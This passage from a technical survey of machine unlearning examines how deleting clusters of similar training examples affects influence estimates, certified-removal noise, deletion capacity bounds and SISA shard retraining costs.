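If the forget set has fewer examples than the model has parameters, the two columns are of the same order, and even the worst choice of examples makes the estimates little worse than a random choice does. If it has 100 times as many examples as the model has parameters, the worst set makes the Newton error about 100 times larger and the gap between the two estimates about ten times larger. These results require both f and d to be far smaller than √n, so they don't apply to modern neural networks. The worst set also gives an upper limit, and a real cluster may have a smaller effect.

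Evidence from networks is less favourable to the influence estimate than Koh and colleagues' results. Heo and colleagues built groups of mutually similar examples and compared the estimate's predictions with the results of full retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from linear classifiers to a small image network. The rank correlation was strong on handwritten digits but close to zero on the harder combinations. Adding a term for the interactions between pairs of deleted examples raised the correlation by up to 0.67. When the examples' effects align, this term grows with the square of the group's size, whereas the ordinary estimate grows only in proportion to the size.

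Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a predicted effect near zero can mean either that every member is unimportant or that members with strong effects cancel each other out. They split a group into clusters, compute each cluster's shift, and reweight these shifts using the curvature that is lost when the group is removed. This predicted changes in test loss better than the plain sum did. But they drew their groups at random and checked the predictions against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, so it remains open how much the method helps with clustered requests.

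### Predicting what the retrained model would output

Another drawback of using distance in parameter space is that training a deep network is random, so there is no single retrained model to measure the distance to. Georgiev and colleagues instead work with the model's outputs, using datamodels.

A datamodel predicts the output on one input x from a list of the examples in the training set. In its linear form, each training example i has a coefficient β_i(x), and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients of the examples present, plus a constant. To find the coefficients, the researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a regression to their outputs. The predicted output after unlearning is then

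original output on x − Σ_{i in F} β_i(x).

For an x in the forget set, one of these coefficients is the effect of x on itself, which corresponds to its memorization score. The others are the effects of the other deleted examples on x. Georgiev and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether the self-effects alone were enough for good predictions. Dropping all the other coefficients made no difference to prediction quality for a random forget set, but it made predictions clearly worse for a non-random one, especially for the worst-predicted examples. Multiplying all the self-effects by a constant did not correct this.

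The effects of similar examples add up for the same reason their gradients do. Suppose a deleted truck's effect on another truck is 1% of its effect on itself. If 1,000 trucks are deleted, the other 999 have a combined effect on each truck of about ten times its effect on itself. If 1,000 random images are deleted instead, and their effects on one another are equally strong but positive as often as negative, the combined effect is typically only about a third of an image's effect on itself. Real effects between unrelated images are presumably weaker still.

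Memorization scores poorly predict how a model changes when a request deletes many similar examples. An ordinary truck image may have a score near zero because the model can learn the same thing from many other truck images. If all the truck images are deleted, the model's output on that image changes completely. Its score doesn't predict this because it measures only the effect of deleting that one image.

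Georgiev and colleagues turn these predictions into an unlearning method called datamodel matching. It first predicts what a retrained model would output on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set, then briefly trains the original model to reproduce those outputs. This gives each deleted example its own target, unlike methods that only raise the loss on the forget set. When the targets were the true outputs of retrained models, this fine-tuning came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of the computation of full retraining to do as well on the forget set. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as true ones.

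They also studied a small linear problem with 100 training points and 400 parameters, and deleted five of the points at random. The directions covered by the retained points contained 24% of the deleted points' squared length, but less than 0.01% of the required parameter change. Nearly all the change was needed in directions about which the retain set contained no information, so training on the retain set alone made slow progress. Adding the forget set with correct targets made progress much faster, at least when the penalty on large weights was moderate.

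The main computation happens before the first request. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 networks to fit the datamodels for CIFAR-10, and left this training out of the 5% figure because the same datamodels can be used for many requests. If each run takes as much compute as one retraining, even the 1,000-network version saves compute only after more than 1,000 requests. A faster approximation called TRAK cut the compute for fitting about a thousandfold. Its predictions were worse, but the resulting method still beat earlier fine-tuning methods.

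Linear datamodels share a weakness with influence functions because they also add up the separate effects of training examples. The random subsets used to fit them almost never leave out an entire large class, so the regression has little data on what happens when an example's last substitutes are removed. Georgiev and colleagues found that the predictions carried over well to small non-random forget sets, but this does not show how accurate they would be for a request to delete all 5,000 trucks. The researchers tested only single requests, on image classifiers with few classes, and expect that the datamodels might need refitting after many updates.

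## What a clustered request does to a deletion certificate

A Newton step usually leaves a small error, and a deletion certificate, the proof behind certified unlearning, requires enough random noise to hide that error. The amount of noise needed depends on which examples the model has to unlearn.

### Certified removal, step by step

Guo and colleagues designed their procedure, certified removal, for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. On a dataset D of n examples, the training loss is

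L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²,

where w is the vector of weights, x_i and y_i are the input and label of example i, ℓ is a convex loss such as the logistic loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Before training, the developer draws a random vector b and adds b·w to the loss. The entries of b are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer must keep them secret. The added term tilts the loss in a random direction, so the trained weights end up slightly away from the true optimum.

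When a request to delete m examples arrives, the developer updates the weights with one Newton step for the whole batch:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ.

Δ is the sum of the deleted examples' gradients, each including that example's share of the penalty, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set.

Exact retraining would bring the gradient of the noisy loss on the retain set to zero. The Newton step leaves a small gradient u instead. Someone who has the weights and the retain set can compute the gradient of the loss without the noise term, which is −b for the retrained model and u − b for the unlearned one. To tell the two models apart, they would have to notice that a random vector has shifted by u. If u is short compared with σ, they cannot do this reliably. The (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as

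‖u‖ ≤ σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the length of u can be up to 23% of σ.

This limit applies to all deletions combined. After each batch, the developer calculates an upper bound on the new error and adds it to a running total. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer retrains from scratch on the remaining data, with fresh noise.

In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, one update took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. Guo and colleagues also tested the procedure on a million photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset, using features from a network trained on public images. Settings that allowed more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and a single class in that experiment has 100,000 images.

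### Why similar examples use up the allowance

Guo and colleagues prove that after a batch of m deletions,

‖u‖ ≤ γ(n − m) · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)).

Here C is the maximum length of one example's loss gradient, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The proof assumes every input has length at most 1. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. For a squared loss, γ = 0, so the Newton step is exact and even deleting a whole class requires no noise.

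The first bound depends on the data through the length of the actual update, H⁻¹Δ. The second replaces that length with its largest possible value. Each deleted example adds at most C from its loss and C from the penalty, so Δ has length at most 2mC, and the penalty alone gives H a curvature of at least λ(n − m) in every direction. The procedure uses a tighter version of the first bound, which also grows with the square of the update's length.

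The bound depends on the square of the summed gradient, so clustering affects the certificate more than it affects the distance the weights must move. The summed gradient grows with √m for random examples and with m for a cluster, so the bound grows roughly with m for random examples and with m² for a cluster.

Suppose a logistic regression has 100,000 training examples and a penalty of λ = 0.01, and a request covers 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a typical gradient has length 0.2 and the cluster's mean gradient has length 0.1. The calculation counts only the curvature from the penalty. The table shows how much noise each kind of request would need for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The last column gives the typical effect of that noise on the log-odds of a prediction for an input of length 1.

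| Forget set | Length of Δ | Bound on ‖u‖ | σ needed | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.004 |
| Clustered | 100 | 253 | 1,110 | 1.1 |
| Worst case | 2,000 | 101,000 | 443,000 | 443 |

A log-odds shift of 1.1 raises a predicted probability of 50% to 75%. A shift of 443 outweighs everything the model has learned, because the penalty keeps the rest of the log-odds below 100. Doubling the request to 2,000 examples doubles the bound for the random set to 2.0 and quadruples it for the cluster to about 1,020. With σ = 10, the allowance would cover a batch of about 2,200 random examples but only about 95 from the cluster.

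These figures describe how much noise the proof requires, which can be far more than is needed to hide the actual error. On the handwritten digits, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, which was also far above the true error.

The bound grows with m² only when the developer deletes the cluster in one batch. If the developer deletes one example at a time and updates the Hessian after each deletion, the bounds add up. In the example above, 1,000 separate deletions from the cluster would use about 1.0 of the allowance, the same as random ones, if each example's gradient still had a length of 0.2 when it was deleted. In practice the gradients grow, because the model's confidence on the cluster's remaining members falls as others are deleted, but the worst case is about 101, compared with 101,000 for a single batch. The drawback is computing time,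 since 1,000 updates to the digit classifier at 0.04 seconds each would take 40 seconds, more than twice as long as retraining it.

### Who pays for the noise

The developer has to choose the noise level σ before training, without knowing which deletions people will request. A certificate that covers any m deletions without retraining needs enough noise for the worst forget set of that size. The model has this noise from the start, so it loses accuracy to cover clustered requests even if every request turns out to be random.

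Guo and colleagues avoid much of this loss of accuracy by checking the data-dependent bound after each request. This lets the developer choose a smaller σ, but a clustered request can then use up the allowance and force retraining. Clustering therefore reduces accuracy less but adds computing time, mostly for the clustered requests themselves.

Deleting a single unusual example can also use a lot of the allowance. When Guo and colleagues ranked the handwritten digits by the length of the update needed to remove them, the ten with the longest updates were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten with the shortest were typical ones. Deleting unusual data can therefore exhaust the allowance early and force retraining, and someone could exploit this by contributing odd records and later withdrawing them. Deleting one typical member of a large class uses little of the allowance, but deleting a large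 batch of them uses a lot.

### Attempts to reduce the noise

Many certificates borrow their noise level from differential privacy, which uses the global sensitivity, the largest change that m examples could make to the result in any possible dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, show that unlearning often needs much less. The unlearned and retrained models share the same retain set R, so the noise only has to hide changes around that particular set. They define the retain sensitivity of a result f as

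RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where the maximum runs over all sets Z of up to m examples, and prove that noise in proportion to it is enough.

The median is a simple example. In the worst dataset, about half the numbers are 0 and the rest are 1, so adding a few numbers can move the median from 0 to 1. If 10,001 numbers are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding 100 more can move the median by at most 50 places, or 0.005, so the noise can be 200 times smaller. The median moves this far only when all 100 numbers fall on the same side of it, as in a clustered request. A random 100 would typically move it by only about five places. Random requests therefore still get more noise than they need, but the excess is much smaller than in the worst dataset.

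For the Newton step, Heinzler and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, with limits on its gradient and on how fast its Hessian changes. Older analyses use only the curvature λ from the penalty. Replacing λ with the retain set's minimum curvature λ_R multiplies the required noise by (λ/λ_R)³. By their formulas, with λ = 0.0001 and weights of length at most 1, the noise for logistic regression falls by a factor of about 130,000 on handwritten digits compressed to 15 features. With 50 features, it falls by a factor of only about 3 because some directions have almost no curvature.

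A clustered request can reduce this gain, because λ_R is the curvature in the retain set's flattest direction and a deleted class may have supplied much of the curvature there. If λ_R halves, the noise must be eight times larger. A random request of the same size would leave λ_R about the same. Heinzler and colleagues didn't test class deletions, and their accuracy experiments set the noise for a change of one example. In those experiments, the new noise level allowed accuracy close to that of retraining even with weak penalties, where accuracy at the usual level was almost at chance.

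Another option is to let the certificate's guarantee vary with the individual forget set, as Heinzler and colleagues say a method by Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) does. This could spare random requests the extra measures that clustered ones need, but not everyone would get the same protection.

The usual bounds also fail when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, because they grow with the dataset instead of shrinking. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) analyze a typical dataset instead of the worst possible one. They assume a convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and features drawn independently from one Gaussian distribution, and they let the certificate fail on a small fraction of datasets. For m deletions from n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the distance to the retrained model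 is √(m³/n) after one Newton step and m³/n after two. Even for a single deletion, the noise needed to hide the error left after one step spoils the predictions. Two steps are enough for a few deletions from a large dataset. With a million examples, their formula gives two steps for one deletion, three for nine and five for 50.

Their theorem requires m to grow more slowly than the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million examples. A class that makes up a tenth of the data would have 100,000 examples and grow in proportion to n, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Below the limit, the certificate covers every forget set. But the theorem assumes the data form a single Gaussian cloud, which has no tight groups of similar examples, so even the worst forget set is probably milder than a real cluster. The simulations of Zou and colleagues use the same kind of data, so they don't test such clusters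 either.

He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, try to preserve accuracy by removing less. They estimate each example's value, which is how much the model's performance depends on it. The Newton step removes harmful examples in full and ignores examples with no value. It removes helpful examples only in part, and the more valuable they are, the less it removes. After t rounds of m deletions, the bound on the remaining gradient, now averaged over the retained examples, is

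4βC²m²t / (λ²(n − tm)²) + 4Cmt / (n − tm),

where β limits how fast the Hessian changes. The first term covers the Newton step's error. The second covers the influence that the method deliberately leaves in the model, so a more accurate update cannot reduce it. With C = 1, it is 0.44 after the deletion of a tenth of the data in one round, and the noise has to hide that as well.

This approach could fail completely for a whole class. He and colleagues use several measures of an example's value, and one is the change in performance when that example alone is left out. In their demonstration with 35 points, most had a value of exactly zero. If the same were true of every truck image, a request to delete all trucks would leave the weights unchanged, and the model would still recognise trucks.

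He and colleagues tested random deletions rather than whole-class deletions, removing 1,000 examples in each of 15 rounds. For logistic regression, the weighted update took about 30% as long as retraining. Accuracy was sometimes higher than after retraining, which suits the model's owner but means that the updated model does not match the retrained one. They also report that the remaining gradient always stayed below the certificate's threshold, but this test was easy to pass because, with their settings and the usual constants for logistic regression, the threshold's first term alone is 2,500 after one round, while the gradient can hardly exceed 2 in length.

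### Why deep networks lack usable certificates

All of these proofs need a convex loss, which has no separate minima. The loss of a deep network has many minima, flat stretches and directions that curve downwards, so the Newton bound can fail. Where the curvature is close to zero, H⁻¹ can be arbitrarily large, and so can the error. The retrained network may also settle in a different minimum, so nothing limits its distance from the original.

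Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with both problems by adding restrictions. They add a constant λ, larger than any curvature in the Hessian, to the curvature in every direction, and they cap the length of the weight vector at K during training. They also assume that the gradient and the Hessian change at limited rates. The distance between the updated network and the retrained one is then at most

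2K(MK + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is its smallest curvature, which may be negative. A faster version of the method, which approximates H⁻¹, adds a second term.

The forget set does not appear in this formula, so the bound is the same for one image as for a whole class. As λ grows, the update shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 2K, the greatest possible distance between two weight vectors under the cap. On a CIFAR-10 network, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the bound from 35,078 to 43.8, but the actual distance to the retrained network stayed at about 26.

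For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a bound of 43.8 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 190 in every weight, which would destroy the network. But the unlearned network labelled 83.04% of the test images correctly, the same as the original, so it must have received far less noise. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants in the bound by hand because calculating them for a real network is impractical, and they acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

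Their method was more than ten times as fast as retraining, but on CIFAR-10 it barely changed the network's accuracy on the forget set. The original network labelled 87.97% of those images correctly, the unlearned one 87.83% and the retrained one 82.67%. These are averages over three runs that varied by several points. Across the three datasets, the retrained networks still labelled 83% to 97% of the deleted images correctly, so the forget sets were not whole classes.

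A more practical option is to certify only a network's last layer, which is a linear classifier. The layers below it can be trained on public data, as in the LSUN experiment, or with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues tried the second approach on photographs of house numbers. At ε of about 0.1, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. But the guarantee covered only ten deletions, and removing a whole digit would mean deleting more than 7,000 training images on average.

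## How many deletions the theory allows, and for which requests

The limit of ten deletions in that experiment is an example of a deletion capacity, which Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Remember What You Want to Forget*.

### Two kinds of capacity

Suppose a training set D holds n examples drawn at random from a population. Write L(θ) for the average loss of a model with parameters θ on new cases from that population, L\* for the lowest average loss that any parameters can reach, and θ_F for the parameters after a method has unlearned the forget set F. The utility deletion capacity is the largest f for which

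E[ max L(θ_F) − L\* ] ≤ α,

where the maximum runs over every F inside D with at most f examples. The developer chooses the limit α, which Sekhari and colleagues set at 0.01.

The maximum over F is taken after D is drawn, so F is the most damaging set that someone who has seen all the data could pick, and it may be a whole class. This kind of capacity therefore covers clustered requests, but it is no higher for random requests, even though they are milder.

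Allouah and colleagues define a computational deletion capacity, which limits computing time (including training) instead of loss. Each capacity is easy to maximise if the other doesn't matter. Retraining gives the best accuracy when time is unlimited, and a fixed model that doesn't depend on the data can "unlearn" anything immediately.

### How a biased request differs from a random one

Sekhari and colleagues illustrate the worst case with coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The model is a single number w, and its loss is the squared error. The best value of w is 0.5, and any other value has an excess loss of (w − 0.5)². Training sets w to the average of the flips, and removing deleted flips from that average unlearns them exactly, without adding noise. If only the fit to the remaining data mattered, people could delete all the flips but one.

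Now suppose that only people with a 1 ask for deletion. If half of the 10,000 flips are 1s, deleting 1,000 of the 1s lowers the average to 4,000/9,000, or 0.444, and the excess loss is 0.003. The excess loss reaches the limit of 0.01 after about 1,670 deletions, a sixth of the data. If the deletions are random, the expected excess loss is 0.25 divided by the number of flips left, so it stays within the limit until only 25 flips remain, after 9,975 deletions.

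In the biased case, the average moves by f/(2(n − f)), and the excess loss is the square of that shift. The capacity is therefore about 2n√α for small α.

An argument adapted from a proof by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no unlearning method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The argument uses two populations of numbers, one spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 and the other from 0.30 to 0.80, so their means are 0.50 and 0.55. Deleting the tenth of either population that lies outside the overlap leaves numbers spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.75. An unlearned model has to match one trained on those numbers alone, so it cannot depend on which population they came from. Its estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.025 for one of the two. Halving the gap between the means halves the number of deletions needed and quarters the unavoidable loss, so the capacity can grow no faster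 than n√α.

### Private models that ignore requests

A differentially private model needs no removal step for a single deletion, but its protection is weaker for groups. Suppose that deleting any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Under the rule called group privacy, each further deletion can multiply the probability by this factor again, so the total change can reach a factor of about 2.7 for ten examples and about 22,000 for a hundred. To give a group of m examples the protection that one example had, the developer needs roughly m times as much noise.

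Random groups of samples rarely need that much noise, because the samples' effects on the model largely cancel. But if the model isn't changed in response to deletion requests, its noise can't be adjusted to the group being deleted.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out how many deletions such a model can absorb. For a convex loss and a model with d parameters, the capacity is of the order of

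n · ε · α / √(d · ln(1/δ)).

If the loss is also strongly convex (has a minimum curvature), √α replaces α. The excess loss of the paper's private training method grows in proportion to m, and setting it equal to α gives the formula.

Showing that private models can't do better was harder, because group privacy only gives an upper limit on how much the protection weakens, and the actual weakening may be smaller. Huang and Canonne found a linear loss for which the protection does become m times weaker when it covers m examples instead of one.

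Sekhari and colleagues had already shown that a method can handle more deletions if it looks at the forget set. Their method stores the Hessian after training, takes one Newton step when a request arrives, and then adds noise to the result. The step's error grows with (m/n)², while a private model needs noise in proportion to m/n. For a request covering 1% of the data, that means 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The capacity is of the order of

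n · √ε / (d · ln(1/δ))^¼

at a fixed α. With 10,000 parameters, the fourth root of d is 10 and the square root is 100, so the improvement is about tenfold. The method does not need the retain set when it unlearns, but for a model of this size the Hessian has 100 million entries.

### A capacity that does not shrink with the model

Allouah and colleagues showed that the capacity need not fall with the number of parameters at all. Let B be the largest curvature of the loss, and let α now be the excess loss on the retain set that the developer will accept. Their algorithm has three steps:

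1. Train on all the data until the squared distance to the best parameters is at most αε/(4Bd).
2. When a request arrives, continue training from there on the retain set, until the squared distance to the retain set's best parameters is equally small.
3. Add normally distributed noise with variance α/(2Bd) to every parameter.

A model retrained in the same way ends equally close to the retain set's best parameters. Before noise is added, the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models is therefore at most αε/(Bd), which is 2ε times the noise variance. This bound is enough for an (ε, δ) guarantee, though Allouah and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The noise accounts for at most half of the permitted excess loss, however many parameters the model has.

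The amount of noise is the same for every forget set, unlike in certified removal. Training continues until the error is small, so a clustered request only needs more steps. If each step halves the squared distance, a request that starts with a thousand times the squared distance of another needs only ten more steps.

The remaining loss comes from the missing data. If C limits the length of each example's gradient and λ is the minimum curvature, the excess loss on new cases from this source is at most

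(6BC²/λ²) · (1/n + (f/n)²).

For a large dataset, this gives a capacity on the order of n√α. It matches the upper limit, which Allouah and colleagues take from research on robust mean estimation (estimating an average from tampered data).

The table compares the methods for a strongly convex loss, with a million examples, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and α = 0.01. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between the rows mean much.

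| Method | Order of the capacity | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Private model that ignores requests | n√(αε/d) | 1,000 |
| One Newton step plus noise | n · min(α, √α · ε^¼ / d^¼) | 10,000 |
| Continued training plus noise | n√α | 100,000 |

Continued training also takes less computing time in this comparison. Each of its steps takes one pass over the data, while computing the Hessian takes about as long as 10,000 passes. But once the Hessian is stored, the time for a Newton step doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

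### What this means for a whole class

This capacity covers deleting a whole class, which counts as an "in-distribution" forget set. If the class makes up a tenth of the data, deleting all of it gives (f/n)² = 0.01, so the theory guarantees an excess loss on the order of 0.01.

This guarantee can be weak because the constant can be very large. For the logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 in the previous section, C is 1, B is 0.26 and λ is 0.01, so the constant is 15,600. If a tenth of the data is deleted, the bound on the excess loss is 156, although a model that gives every case a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69. The result shows how the capacity grows with the dataset, but the bound is too loose to be useful for this classifier after that deletion.

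Even an average excess of 0.01 means an excess of 0.1 for each case in the deleted tenth, if it falls entirely on them.

The square root also depends on the assumptions. In the subpopulation model of Cianfarani and Cohen, where every example is unique, each deletion adds the same amount to the error, so the capacity is 2nα, or 2% of the data at α = 0.01. For losses with unbounded gradients, such as squared error in linear regression, Allouah and colleagues have only a weaker bound, which grows with (f/n) · ln n. Constants aside, at α = 0.01 it guarantees about 700 deletions from a million examples, compared with 100,000 under the square root.

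Their experiment compared continued training with differentially private training on a linear regression with 10,000 artificial examples, and the results supported the predicted advantage. But the forget set was 20 examples drawn at random, so the experiment did not test the clustered case.

### Data that never belonged to the population

In the "out-of-distribution" case, only the retain set R, with n − f examples, is a random sample from the population. The excess loss to limit is

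E[ max L(θ_F) − L\* ],

where the expectation is over R and the maximum runs over all possible sets F of up to f examples, which the developer adds to R before training.

Accuracy is hardly a problem when deletions are random, because the retain set is still a fair sample. Ignoring constants, about 1/α retained examples are enough, or 100 for α = 0.01. Deleting a whole class, however, leaves a biased retain set.

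There is no upper limit on the computing time that unlearning one example can take. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a model that is just an average. In a dataset of 1,000 points, one record that lies a million units from the mean of the others shifts the average by 1,000 units. Training that continues from that average therefore starts 1,000 units from its target, while retraining could start from any reasonable guess. The farther the deleted record is from the others, the longer the continued training can take. Subtracting the record would avoid the problem for an average, but most models have no such shortcut.

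Their remedy is to make the original training less sensitive to extreme records. At every step, the method sorts the examples' gradients separately for each parameter, drops the f largest and the f smallest values, and averages the rest. The resulting parameters lie close to the retain set's optimum, whatever the forget set contains. Unlearning then continues with ordinary training on the retain set and adds noise as before. Its time is of the order of

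n · d · log(1 + (d/(αε)) · (f/n) · G),

where G is the average squared length of the retained examples' gradients at their own optimum. Nothing in this formula depends on what the forget set contains.

The proof applies only to strongly convex losses. It also limits f to a third of the data or a fraction 12λ/(5(B − λ)) of it, whichever is smaller. For the logistic regression above, the second limit is 9.6%. The developer must also choose how much to trim before knowing which data people will ask to delete.

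Allouah and colleagues tested the method on a linear regression with 1,000 artificial examples, of which they deleted 1, 100 or 450. They first added 1,000 to the label of each example to be deleted. Unlearning could take ten times as many steps when it started from ordinary training as when it started from trimmed training. They found the same pattern on Californian housing data. Deleting 450 examples exceeds the theorem's limit of a third, so the method can work beyond the range of the proof, at least when all the bad records are wrong in the same way.

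### What trimming does to a small class

Trimming can't distinguish a corrupted record from a legitimate but unusual one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples belong to a rare class, and a very simple classifier gives every example the same probability q of belonging to that class. The gradient for its single parameter is q − 1 for each rare example and q for each of the others. In ordinary training, these gradients sum to zero at q = 5%, the correct share.

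If the method drops the 100 lowest and 100 highest gradients, it drops all 50 rare examples, whose gradients are among the lowest. The remaining 800 gradients all come from the common class and push q down, so training drives q towards zero. This protects the model against 100 bad records, but it also leaves the model as if the rare class had already been deleted.

Trimming acts on each parameter separately, so a larger classifier would not necessarily lose every small class completely. The risk is greatest for groups smaller than f whose gradients differ sharply from the rest. These groups are also the hardest to unlearn after ordinary training.

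The damage need not be permanent, because the second stage uses ordinary training, which restores the influence of the remaining rare examples after any request. A developer could also run that stage with an empty forget set before releasing the model, and keep the trimmed parameters only as a starting point for later requests. Allouah and colleagues did not examine minority classes or test this option.

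### When most examples are free to delete

All these results protect against an attacker who may have every remaining training example. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) instead assumes that an attacker can obtain only what the system still stores. If a learning method builds its model from a small "core set" and discards everything else, deleting a discarded example requires no change to the model.

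Their linear classifier goes through the training examples in turn and keeps an example x only if

xᵀA⁻¹x > n^(−κ),

where the matrix A records the directions of the examples kept so far and the developer sets κ between 0 and 1. The left side is large when few earlier examples point in a similar direction. When someone deletes a core example, the method refits the classifier to the rest of the core set. The result exactly matches a model trained on that smaller core set. It may differ from the usual retrained model, because full retraining could select new core examples from the data that the method discarded.

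The core set contains at most on the order of d · n^κ · log n examples. For a million examples (n) with ten features (d) and κ = ½, that is about 138,000, ignoring constants, so a random deletion affects the core about one time in seven.

Lu and colleagues also bound the total number of deletions when requests follow a known distribution and each person's chance of asking depends only on their own data. This excludes coordinated requests like the authors' guild's. The total is largest when most requests concern well-covered directions, and falls when requests concentrate on uncommon directions.

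Deleting similar examples therefore does not always use many core deletions. Suppose all members of a group have the same input, in a direction that no other example shares. With the settings above, the method keeps roughly the first 1,000 of them. Deleting the whole group then uses about 1,000 core deletions, whether it has 1,000 members or 100,000.

The accuracy guarantee covers neither request. It allows at most about n^κ/(d · log n) core deletions, or seven in this example. For uniformly random requests, the two bounds together allow about five deletions in total if the developer accepts a 10% risk of exceeding the core limit. The constants could change this figure a lot, but κ doesn't affect it because it cancels out. In experiments, though, the method unlearned much faster than the alternatives, with comparable accuracy.

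### Unlearning without the retain set

Forget-only unlearning methods use even less information, receiving just the trained model and the forget set. Several of them work by raising the loss on the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that forget-only unlearning is sometimes impossible.

One of their examples is a classifier that labels a number positive if it is at least as large as the smallest positive training example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 10, 11 and 95, and another has them at 10, 90 and 95. Both produce a threshold of 10. Retraining without the example at 10 gives a threshold of 11 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so its output can't be right for both.

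For a hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the line that separates two classes with the widest gap, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion, so no forget-only method that adds a fixed amount of noise can guarantee a finite ε for all datasets.

Forget-only unlearning works when the model holds enough information. For example, the average of the coin flips and their number are enough to remove any flip. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information other models would have to store. In their construction, if the threshold classifier has 1,024 times as many possible positions as training examples, its threshold carries 10 bits of information about the data. To support any request for up to 100 deletions, the model would have to store about 1,000 bits, minus an allowance for approximate unlearning.

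They also construct a case for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, in which the positive and negative labels in every category cancel out. The fitted weights are all zero, whichever of the possible datasets produced them. But after one example is deleted, the labels in its category no longer cancel, and the correct new weight depends on how many examples that category had. To handle even one deletion, the model would need to store an amount of information that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

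These requirements apply to methods that must handle every possible request. If the threshold classifier has 1,000 positive examples, deleting ten at random has a 99% chance of leaving the smallest one in place, so that the threshold is still correct. Deleting the ten smallest means the threshold must move, and the method can find its new position only if the model has stored the eleventh smallest.

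## Retraining only part of the model: when clustering raises or lowers the cost

A developer who keeps all the training data can reduce the computation needed for retraining by letting each example affect only a small part of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues do this with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

### Shards, slices and votes

SISA training has four steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into S shards of equal size, with each example in exactly one shard.
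2. Divide each shard into slices and train a separate model on each shard. Start with the first slice, save a copy of the model, add the second slice, save another copy, and so on. The models share no information during training.
3. To classify a new input, collect a prediction from every model and take a majority vote.
4. When people request deletions, remove their examples. In each affected shard, go back to the last copy saved before the first affected slice, and retrain from there.

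This is exact unlearning because the unchanged models never used the deleted examples. The reference is also an ensemble, produced by running SISA from scratch on the retain set with newly drawn shards.

Most of the reduction in retraining comes from sharding. For a single deletion at a random position, slicing reduces retraining by at most a third on average. When a shard has many deletions, slicing avoids almost no retraining, because at least one of them is probably in an early slice.

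With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points.

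### How many shards a request hits

A deleted example has a probability of 1/S of lying in any particular shard. All f deletions therefore miss that shard with a probability of about (1 − 1/S)^f, and the expected number of shards hit is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^f).

For 20 shards and 20 deletions, this is 20 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 12.8.

| Deletions in one batch | Expected shards hit, out of 20 | Share of the ensemble to retrain |
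|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 20.0 | 100% |

Handling the 20 deletions one at a time would take 20 shard retrainings, about as much work as retraining the whole ensemble once. Even when deletions were batched, Bourtoule and colleagues found a speed-up only if the number of deletions was less than about three times the number of shards.

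The formula includes the number of deletions but not their content. If the developer assigns examples to shards at random, and the people requesting deletion don't know the assignment, deleting 20 trucks affects 12.8 shards on average, the same as deleting 20 random images. Deleting all 5,000 CIFAR-10 trucks means retraining every shard because the class is large, not because its images are alike. Deleting 5,000 random images also means retraining every shard.

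Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for requests much smaller than a whole class. Citing Google's figures on delisting, they expect people to withdraw about one example in a million, whereas a single class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

### What sharding does to a small class

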